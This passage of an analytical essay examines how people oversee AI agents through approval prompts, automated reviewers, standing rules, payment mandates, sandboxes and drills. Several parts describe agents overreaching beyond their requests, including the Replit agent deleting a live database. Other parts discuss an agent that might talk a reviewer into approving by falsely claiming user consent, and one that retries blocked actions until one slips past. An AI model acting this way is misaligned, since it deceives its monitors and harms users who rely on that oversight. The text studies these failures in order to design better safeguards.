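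The survey covered decisions about people, not agents that act for them, so it supports the general principle better than any particular rule for agents. These preferences also may not be firmly settled. When the human and the algorithm offered the same price and speed, 48% of those first assigned to the algorithm chose it, compared with 28% of those first assigned to a human. The first assignment was random but changed the share choosing the algorithm by 20 percentage points, so people's use of a default such as auto mode is weak evidence of what they prefer.

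People may also accept an algorithm in advance but want a human to step in after it decides against them. The survey software denied payment to participants who failed an attention check, and more than 20 of them asked the researchers to overrule it. They would have had the same reason to appeal a human's decision, but their requests show why the GDPR keeps the right to human intervention even after someone has consented to an automated decision.

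### What a user's consent can't cover

Bambauer and Risch limit their argument to choices that affect only the person who makes them. It doesn't cover a client whose confidential file an agent sends to the wrong person, because the client never agreed to that risk. The AI Act's Recital 13 (*Recital 13 Deployer*, ai-act-law.eu) notes that using an AI system may affect people other than the deployer. But its definition of a deployer leaves out private users, who can harm others just as easily.

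Consent is also weak if the user doesn't understand what she is permitting, as may happen with a standing rule that lets the AI run any Python program. This objection doesn't apply to a programmer who knows what the rule permits and accepts the risk. It justifies clearer information and safer defaults, but not a ban on delegating.

The risk of an irreversible mistake is another reason for caution, even if only the user would be harmed, because she can't withdraw her consent once, for example, a payment has gone through. Asking her to confirm only irreversible actions would interfere with her freedom much less than asking before every action.

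Permission to delegate also doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. If an agent orders ten printers instead of one, the user, the shop and the agent's provider may each blame another. Whether the order binds the user is a question of contract law, not of the AI Act's oversight duties. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* analyses the validity of such autonomous actions separately from the Act's risk categories. It also argues that oversight needs to shift towards the "orchestration layer", where several agents and outside systems interact. A purchase may involve the user's agent, the shop's agent and a payment service, so an approval prompt from one of them may not show the whole transaction.

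### When oversight legitimises a bad system

Requiring people to oversee a system may make matters worse if they can't do it well. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies describe. Second, the policies still make flawed systems seem safe to use, and they shift blame from the leaders and vendors who chose a system to the workers who operate it.

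One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it has some influence on sentences, and there is no reason to use one that doesn't.

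Another example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the investigators, because they had chosen to deploy it.

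Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could use the system.

The best reply is that oversight can be useful as one safeguard among several. Article 14 describes it as particularly important for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). A provider can't legally sell an inaccurate hiring system just because a manager will check its results. People also catch some errors. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's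 mistakes.

This reply works for high-risk systems if regulators enforce the other requirements once they apply. It is much weaker for an ordinary consumer agent, which doesn't have to meet them. An approval prompt may then be the main safeguard, and if the agent does harm, its seller can point out that the user clicked "allow".

Green designed the proposal for public agencies, and no public body reviews an email agent before its launch. But companies could still meet the proposal's demand for evidence. Before relying on approval prompts to prevent harm, a seller would have to show that the people who answer them stop harmful actions.

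## How can approval requests be made worth reading?

A seller who had to show that approval prompts stop harmful actions could change how often the agent asks, what each request shows and how much effort it takes to answer. Detailed requests take longer to read, so users will tolerate fewer of them, but users who see fewer requests can give each one more attention.

Many products offer only extremes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) looked at five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users couldn't always control the guardrails. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a different extreme as the dominant practice at the time, in which the agent works from start to finish and the user inspects only the final result.

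### How often should an agent ask?

Each request to approve a harmless action can use up attention the user needs for a dangerous one later. But asking less often helps only if the agent still asks about enough of the dangerous actions.

Anthropic reported that its paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose users catch dangerous actions at the same rates, and 100 such actions come up late in long sessions. If the agent asks about every action, tired users catch about 5 of them. A filter could instead let most actions run and forward so few requests that users stay as attentive as they were at the start. If it forwards 60 of the 100 dangerous actions, users catch 17% of them, or about 10. If it forwards only 20, they catch about 3, which is worse than asking every time. At these rates, the filter does better than asking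 every time if it forwards more than 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%, of the dangerous actions.

This calculation assumes that answering prompts caused the drop from 17% to 5%, although the two rates came from different people. It also assumes that users stay at 17% as long as requests are rare, that the forwarded actions are as easy to recognise as the average dangerous one, and that the actions the filter doesn't forward run.

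The assumption that dangerous actions come late in a session matters most. Testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands overall, because many testers saw the command before answering 50 prompts. If dangerous actions are spread through sessions in the same way, the filter has to forward 80% of them (13.6 ÷ 17) to catch as many as asking every time would.

Both catch rates are also poor. Even if a perfect filter forwarded all 100 dangerous actions and nothing else, users would catch only 17 of them. If clearer requests raised the early rate to 50%, users would catch 30 of the 60 dangerous actions that the weaker filter forwarded, so improving the requests could help more than improving the filter.

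*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the same trade-off. Simple rules and an AI model scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending 64% of actions to the reviewer worked best, letting 42% of the dangerous ones through.

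As Turan says, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence about real people. The 64% also isn't a suitable target for a real product, because two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, and real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

A filter also needs a threshold for what counts as risky. Turan had AI play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If real users differ as much, a single threshold will send some of them needless requests or let through actions that others would have wanted to see.

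### What should a request show?

Some requests don't contain the information a person needs to judge them. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an external auditor "summary totals only", but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks for approval to send it. Even someone who reads the request carefully would find no reason in it to refuse.

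In their experiment, people who saw only a short description of each action refused 45.0% of unsafe requests. Three other groups of 20 saw more. The first saw the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The second also saw the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The third saw the same facts as the log, organised around the consequences of the action. The user's restriction came first, in the original words, followed by the exact action and a statement of its combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People could open the log entries that supported the statement. The statement didn't indicate whether the action broke the rules.

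| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The rate of unsafe approvals was 30.8 percentage points lower with the summary than with the short description, and the change from the short description to the log accounted for almost three-quarters of that difference. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain than the benefit of providing them. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7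 points to an increase of 3.8. They did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

However, people took about twice as long to answer requests with the summary as those with the short description, found the work much more demanding and refused more harmless requests. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and that the rates in the table still apply. Summaries would stop one or two more dangerous actions than short descriptions, but they would also lead to about 58 more refusals of harmless ones and take nearly five more hours to answer. If a filter forwarded only 20 requests, the extra reading would take less than six minutes. Detailed requests are therefore much easier to justify when the agent asks rarely, although people might read them less carefully in everyday use, where danger is much rarer than in the experiment.

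The summary did no better than the log when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they read the summary or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short when data has passed through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

A summary's accuracy also depends on the software that produces it. In a separate test, the monitoring program behind the summaries detected 107 of 120 violations, reported that it lacked evidence for six, and missed seven. The researchers recommend telling users when evidence is missing, because they may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

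### When clearer information makes people too confident

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces, the records that an agent leaves of its work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The researchers used Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse websites and show its user each step. Microsoft developed the agent, and most of the researchers work there.

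In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common error was to estimate the price for a child when it couldn't find one. It did this six times, and participants noticed only three times. The estimate was in the trace, but the trace was long and repetitive.

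The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different questions, so this isn't a fair comparison. But the flowchart may have done worse because an agent can follow sensible steps and still copy the wrong number. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable.

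For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this design with the original. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new design and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. When they correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the original, but this difference could be due to chance. When they wrongly accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the original. The study was too small to estimate this increase precisely, and it could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

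The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got one. The summaries in Hossain and colleagues' experiment drew on a separate record of what the agent had done, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with those summaries than with the log. The source of the information may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in what people reviewed, which was finished answers in one and actions awaiting approval in the other. Until someone tests this directly, a seller has good reason to take the facts in a request from system records and to avoid marking the agent's claims as confirmed.

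Stating assumptions seems more promising. Participants praised the stated assumptions, and some used them to find errors. In the aquarium task, for instance, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. An email agent could tell its user that it had treated every unopened message from a company as a newsletter. She might then realize that it may have included her electricity bills.

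A good request also has to cover what users care about. Salerno and colleagues found that programmers want to know whether an action matches what they asked for, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. A prompt that shows only a delete command covers none of this. A better one might tell the user that the agent would move 2,140 messages to the bin, that she can restore them for 30 days, that 37 of them come from people she has written to, and that she had asked only for suggestions.

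### How much effort should an answer take?

Even a well-written request is useless if the user clicks "allow" before reading it. Designers can make that harder with cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, habitual decision so that the person has to think. Doctors use forms of it, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

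When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. They also found the right ingredient more often with forcing, 27% of the time instead of 8%. But people who worked without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people made about as many correct decisions with forcing as without it.

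Users also tended to dislike the forcing designs that protected them, which they found more complex. People who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. But the average difference in how much people wanted to use the two kinds of system was small and could have been due to chance. A worse problem for a product meant for everyone is that only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited on the strictest measure of a correct decision.

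Later results are mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-written plans, which are closer to what an agent shows its user, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving a verdict, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

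No group accepted flawed work significantly less often than the control group. According to the paper's abstract, questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, and people who answered them did accept flawed work less often than people who answered the what-if questions. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate judgements than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although people who answered them accepted flawed work most often. A seller that chose between designs by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

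*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises two other sets of results. In an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

Together, these results suggest that sellers should make checking easier before they consider making approval harder. A 30-second wait doesn't help someone who can't tell from the request what a command will do. The waits also add up if the agent asks often. Wang and colleagues note that one programming task can trigger dozens of prompts. With 40 prompts, the waits would total 20 minutes, and many users would probably turn the prompts off.

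If a seller does require effort from users before they approve an action, the task should make them think about the possible harm. Before a mass deletion, for example, an agent could ask the user how many messages she expects to lose, then show her the real number. This adapts the design in which people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. A large difference would reveal a misunderstanding, whereas typing "confirm" could soon become another habit. Buçinca and colleagues tested advice about meals and Ghosh and colleagues tested writing tasks, so neither experiment shows whether asking such a question would work for an agent's actions, or how long the effect would last.

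### Actions that users can't take back

Approval requests make the best use of a user's limited attention when they come just before an action she can't undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person doesn't provide meaningful control if she steps in after the consequential change or gets the wrong evidence.

Such requests could be rare. If about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's February study suggested, an agent that asked only about those would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions. At 33 seconds each, the median time for a summary of consequences, they would take less than five minutes in total. Short prompts for all 1,000 actions, at 16 seconds each, would take about four and a half hours. Anthropic made automated review the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems their customers depend on.

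This approach requires the agent, or the software around it, to recognise which actions are irreversible. Some actions, such as deletions, become irreversible only after a while. The agent could therefore delete a message without asking, show the user the deadline for objecting, and ask before it empties the bin.

An agent should ask before taking an action that other people will see, even if the user can reverse it. A user can restore the earlier version of a shared document, but a colleague may already have read the new one. A request to send a message should show the final text, the recipients and any attachments, to prevent the kind of delegation regret that students felt over OpenClaw's email. If the text, recipients or attachments change after the user approves the request, the agent should ask again.

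Users also need more options than "allow" and "refuse". Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. A user reviewing an email, for example, may want to correct one sentence or remove one recipient. If she can only send it as it is or abandon it, she has a reason to send it with a small mistake.

The agent can keep drafting messages while finished ones wait for approval, so that the user can read them in one sitting. Two participants in the same study wanted the agent to group its clarifying questions like this. Grouping approvals is riskier, because a "send all" button would let the user approve a message she hasn't read along with eleven she has.

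## What can replace approval of every step?

If an agent asks for approval only before actions that its user can't undo or that other people will see, it takes most actions without asking. Something other than an approval prompt then has to prevent or repair mistakes in those actions. Each alternative still requires work from the user, such as writing rules beforehand or checking results afterwards, and the evidence that people do this work well is uneven.

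### Automated review

Claude Code's auto mode lets an action run without review if it can't change anything (such as reading or searching files), if it's an edit inside the user's project, or if a narrow standing rule allows it. The rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to a separate AI model. Anthropic instructs this model to make a fast yes-or-no decision first and to block when in doubt. If the first decision is to block, the model looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.

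The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because an agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. Withholding this material makes some actions harder to judge. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel one particular job on a shared computer, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

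Anthropic's March 2026 tests show what the slower check changes:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from employees' work) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check mainly keeps harmless actions from being blocked. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast filter alone would block about 850, and the two together block about 40. But the slower check also releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped, so the 17% miss rate partly results from a decision to favour fewer interruptions.

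Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved the question of how much the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't clearly permit a command that overwrites the project's stored history. The 17% is also uncertain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. And the sample includes only overreach that somebody noticed, because Anthropic collected cases that employees had refused or that were discovered later.

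When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It may ask the user for permission, but the user doesn't have to step in until the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then goes back to manual approval, or shuts down if nobody is there to ask.

These limits don't reliably stop an agent that keeps trying. Suppose an agent tries three overreaching actions and the reviewer has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, at least one action gets through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The figure would be lower, though still at least 17%, if the reviewer tended to judge all three alike. The user may hear about actions the reviewer blocked, but not about those it missed.

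In the later comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The comparison is limited because people chose their own mode and because Anthropic drew the sessions only from customers who had agreed to share their data for training and analysis.

Looking only at flagged sessions could produce the gap by itself. If each mode had the same number of sessions and 20 in each caused serious harm, the modes would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 320 manual sessions and 830 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions that caused serious harm would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. Anthropic published the percentages but not the numbers of flagged sessions, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

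After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on attacks designed to defeat it fell from 12% to 7%, but these tests don't measure how often it fails in ordinary work.

### Standing rules

An automated reviewer has to infer what the user would allow, whereas users who write standing rules decide this themselves in advance. In August 2026, Yan ran an experiment with 113 people to test whether writing such rules gives better protection.

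In the study, one group approved or refused all 18 actions in the simulated day, and another first wrote four rules. For a third group, an AI model let 8 harmless actions run and sent the participant only the other 10, which included all the overreach.

| Who decided | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
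| A model first, then the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The participant's standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar in the original random sample. The rules also saved little or no time, because participants had to write them first.

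The rules did badly because most of them (114 of 140) were set to "ask", which postponed the decision. Participants then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about, and only 15 others ran automatically under an "allow" rule. If participants had approved overreach at the same rate as the people who answered every prompt (40.3%), about 95 overreaching actions would have gone ahead instead of 148, and the rules would have protected them about as well as step-by-step approval.

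Participants had some reason to choose "ask" over "never". For reading private data, 23 of 35 chose "ask". Every such attempt that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything they needed, but they couldn't know this when they wrote the rule. In other categories, a "never" rule could block useful work. Of the 42 actions that "never" rules stopped, the user's tasks required 11.

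In this experiment, people with standing rules approved more overreach, even though they answered about 11 prompts instead of 18. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that people approve prompts carelessly, if the carelessness comes from having to answer a large number of them.

One reason is that approval meant different things in the two settings. Anthropic's paid testers almost certainly made a mistake when they approved the planted command. In Yan's experiment, overreach included a $12 travel insurance policy that some people would want, so participants could have approved it on purpose. That experiment was also too short to cause much fatigue.

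Preference doesn't fully explain the approvals either. Before the simulated day, participants had said which of several actions an assistant should never take. Their "ask" rules later sent 56 such actions to them for approval, and they approved 24. The actions may have seemed more reasonable in context, or people may have felt safer because they had set a rule, but the experiment can't show which.

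Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so the rules group had no obvious reason to change its approach. Yan recommends showing users, before they choose an "ask" rule, examples of what it will send back to them. Narrower rules might also help. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software could propose an "allow" rule for that colleague and ask the user to confirm it.

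### Approving a plan

A user can approve a plan for one job instead of writing general rules. She may understand what the agent will do overall better than she understands individual commands. Claude Code's users do reject plans far more often than single requests.

However, a plan can't cover everything. Wang and colleagues point out that users can't specify every permission in advance, because new steps emerge while the agent works. A plan to answer a landlord's email, for instance, doesn't include the text of the reply, so the user can't judge it. People also overlook errors in plans, even after exercises designed to make them think harder, like those Ghosh and colleagues used.

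An approved plan protects the user during the job only if software enforces it. A program can enforce a list of 212 particular messages by stopping the agent if it tries to delete any other message, but it can't enforce "delete old newsletters", because someone has to interpret "old".

### Spending limits and payment mandates

Payment companies are building enforceable approvals of this kind for shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has authorised in digitally signed "mandates". Users who are present approve the exact basket and price. They can also approve limits in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $150, and the agent may then buy within those limits while they are away.

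Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant must check that the order fits the constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credential must check the payment. Both must use ordinary program code for these checks, not a language model. The specification also recommends that an advance mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish the task.

The shopping agent still drafts the mandate. If it has misunderstood the user, it will draft the wrong constraints, and she has to notice this before signing. The protocol requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run the signing screen, but she still has to read an approval prompt.

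Constraints also fail to catch anything the user didn't think to include. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of a nonrefundable flight that is within budget but on the wrong date. A date range would prevent that mistake, but not a 12-hour stopover. An agent can likewise stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026).

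AP2 prohibits an agent from reusing an advance mandate unless the previous attempt failed. But it makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, while also treating that agent as a potential attacker. To stop an agent from using one mandate to buy ten printers from ten shops, a payment provider would need to check for reuse itself.

Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents in September 2026. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Writing for Mastercard, Fourez (2026) describes it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. Such a record can help settle a dispute, but only after the agent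 has made a wrong purchase. When Fortune, which published Sataua's article, asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the user's instructions, Mastercard didn't specify.

Visa's controls are similar. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, at launch users could set dollar limits and merchant categories in advance or receive approval prompts in real time. Visa's developer documentation describes purchase instructions that consumers approve and controls built into the payment network. In September Visa was still deploying the product.

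A bank can set its own limits on agents. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a customer's card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The block doesn't depend on customers' attention, but it also stops those who want to delegate.

These limits can prevent large losses even if nobody is watching, because a program enforces them. Neither AP2's specification nor Mastercard's announcement includes a user test of whether shoppers can write good constraints. Few people may want to shop this way yet. In a survey of British and American fashion shoppers that the payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned, only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance.

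### Restricted work areas and undo

In a restricted work area, such as Codex's sandbox, the user doesn't have to judge each action, but she has to set sensible boundaries and keep them up to date. Anthropic describes this approach as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

Users who tire of this work may make the area too large. Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's access, and that products offer no systematic way to narrow it again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they link to settings that gave the agent access to live systems during development work. Access that expires when a job ends would counter this widening.

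With undo, the agent acts first and the user has to notice any mistake while it can still be reversed. Yan proposes a short countdown in which the user could cancel a reversible action before it happens, and an option to undo it afterwards. The experiment didn't test this proposal.

A countdown protects a user only if she sees it before it ends. If she briefly checks on the agent every 30 minutes, a one-minute countdown gives her about a one in 30 chance of seeing a given action in time. Holding the action until her next check would be slower but wouldn't depend on luck. For actions she can still undo weeks later, a daily list of changes would probably be enough, provided she reads it.

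### Enforced stops and questions from the agent

With an enforced stop, the user still has to notice the problem and reach the control in time, as Summer Yue had to, so it works better as a last resort than as a replacement for approval. A program could also trigger the stop automatically, for instance when an email agent moves more than 50 messages in a minute.

Agents can also prevent mistakes by asking what the user means. These questions are a good use of the user's attention, because often only the user knows the answer. Wang and colleagues cite research in which clarifying questions improved agents' success on tasks with incomplete instructions by up to 74%. That figure measures task success, not whether users stayed in control.

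An agent that asks only when its confidence is low won't ask before making a confident mistake. The trivia agent that answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence would not have asked for help. A designer can instead require the agent to ask whenever an instruction leaves out a fact the action depends on. For example, "Delete my old mail" doesn't include a cutoff date, so the agent would have to ask for one.

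### A design for an email agent

No single mechanism suits everything an email agent does. The choice depends mainly on whether the user can reverse an action and whether she knows something that the software doesn't. One possible design assigns each class of action to one mechanism:

| What the agent does | Mechanism | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and labels mail, writes drafts | Restricted work area | Chooses the folders |
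| Moves up to 50 messages to the bin | Undo for 30 days | Reads a daily list |
| Moves more than 50 messages in one job | Plan approval, enforced message by message | Checks the list before the job starts |
| Empties the bin | Standing rule: never | Empties it herself |
| Sends a message | Approval prompt | Reads the final text, recipients and attachments |
| Opens a link or connects to another service | Automated review | Deals with repeated blocks |
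| Buys something | Payment mandate | Approves the item, price, seller and expiry date |
| Receives an instruction that lacks a necessary fact | Question from the agent | Answers it |

An enforced stop covers all of these. It should work from the user's phone as well as her computer, and cut off mailbox access without passing through the language model.

Most of the remaining interruptions come from sending messages. If the user sends 20 messages through the agent and takes 33 seconds to check each one, she will spend 11 minutes a day on approvals. She could reduce this with narrow standing rules, such as one that lets the agent confirm meetings with named colleagues using fixed wording. A general rule for "routine" messages would leave the agent to decide which messages are routine.

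Automated review is the weakest choice in the table. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of the data leaks made up for its March tests, and a user can't get a leaked file back. Someone whose mailbox contains medical records or clients' contracts should replace automated review with a "never" rule for outside services and make any exceptions herself.

The evidence for these mechanisms varies. Researchers have tested approval prompts and standing rules on people supervising simulated agents, and plan review on writing tasks. Anthropic has compared automated review with human decisions, but only for coding. The case for undo, payment mandates and enforced stops is based more on how they work than on experiments with users. It would take a separate test to find out whether all these mechanisms work together in one email product.

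### Measuring whether the user can still step in

A seller could test this with drills. With the user's consent, the software would occasionally stage a mistake, such as a request to send a contract to the wrong client or a daily list of deleted newsletters that includes bank statements. The drill would not send or delete anything, whatever the user did. The software would record whether she noticed the mistake, whether she responded before the harm would have become permanent, and whether the control she used worked.

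Suppose users notice 120 of 200 staged mistakes, respond in time to 90 of them, and use a control that works in 81 cases. The overall score is 81 out of 200, or about 41%, and the losses at each stage show what to fix. Users missed 80 mistakes, so the display may be unclear or they may have stopped reading it. They responded too late to 30, so actions need a longer delay before they become final. The controls that failed in the other nine cases need repair. These stages correspond roughly to epistemic access, self-control and causal power, three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The seller would also have to count how often people refuse harmless requests.

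Drills have to be rare, because people check more carefully when they expect to find problems. One drill every two months for each of 1,200 users would produce about 600 results a month, enough to estimate a score of 41% to within about 4 percentage points. The score would measure the product, not any one user's vigilance. The seller would benefit from staging mistakes that are easy to spot, so an outside organisation should choose them.

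The stop control needs a separate test that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A tester could have the agent start a mass deletion in a copy of a mailbox, press stop on a phone, and count how many more messages it deletes. The tester should repeat this while the agent is busy with a long command, when a typed order is most likely to go unread.
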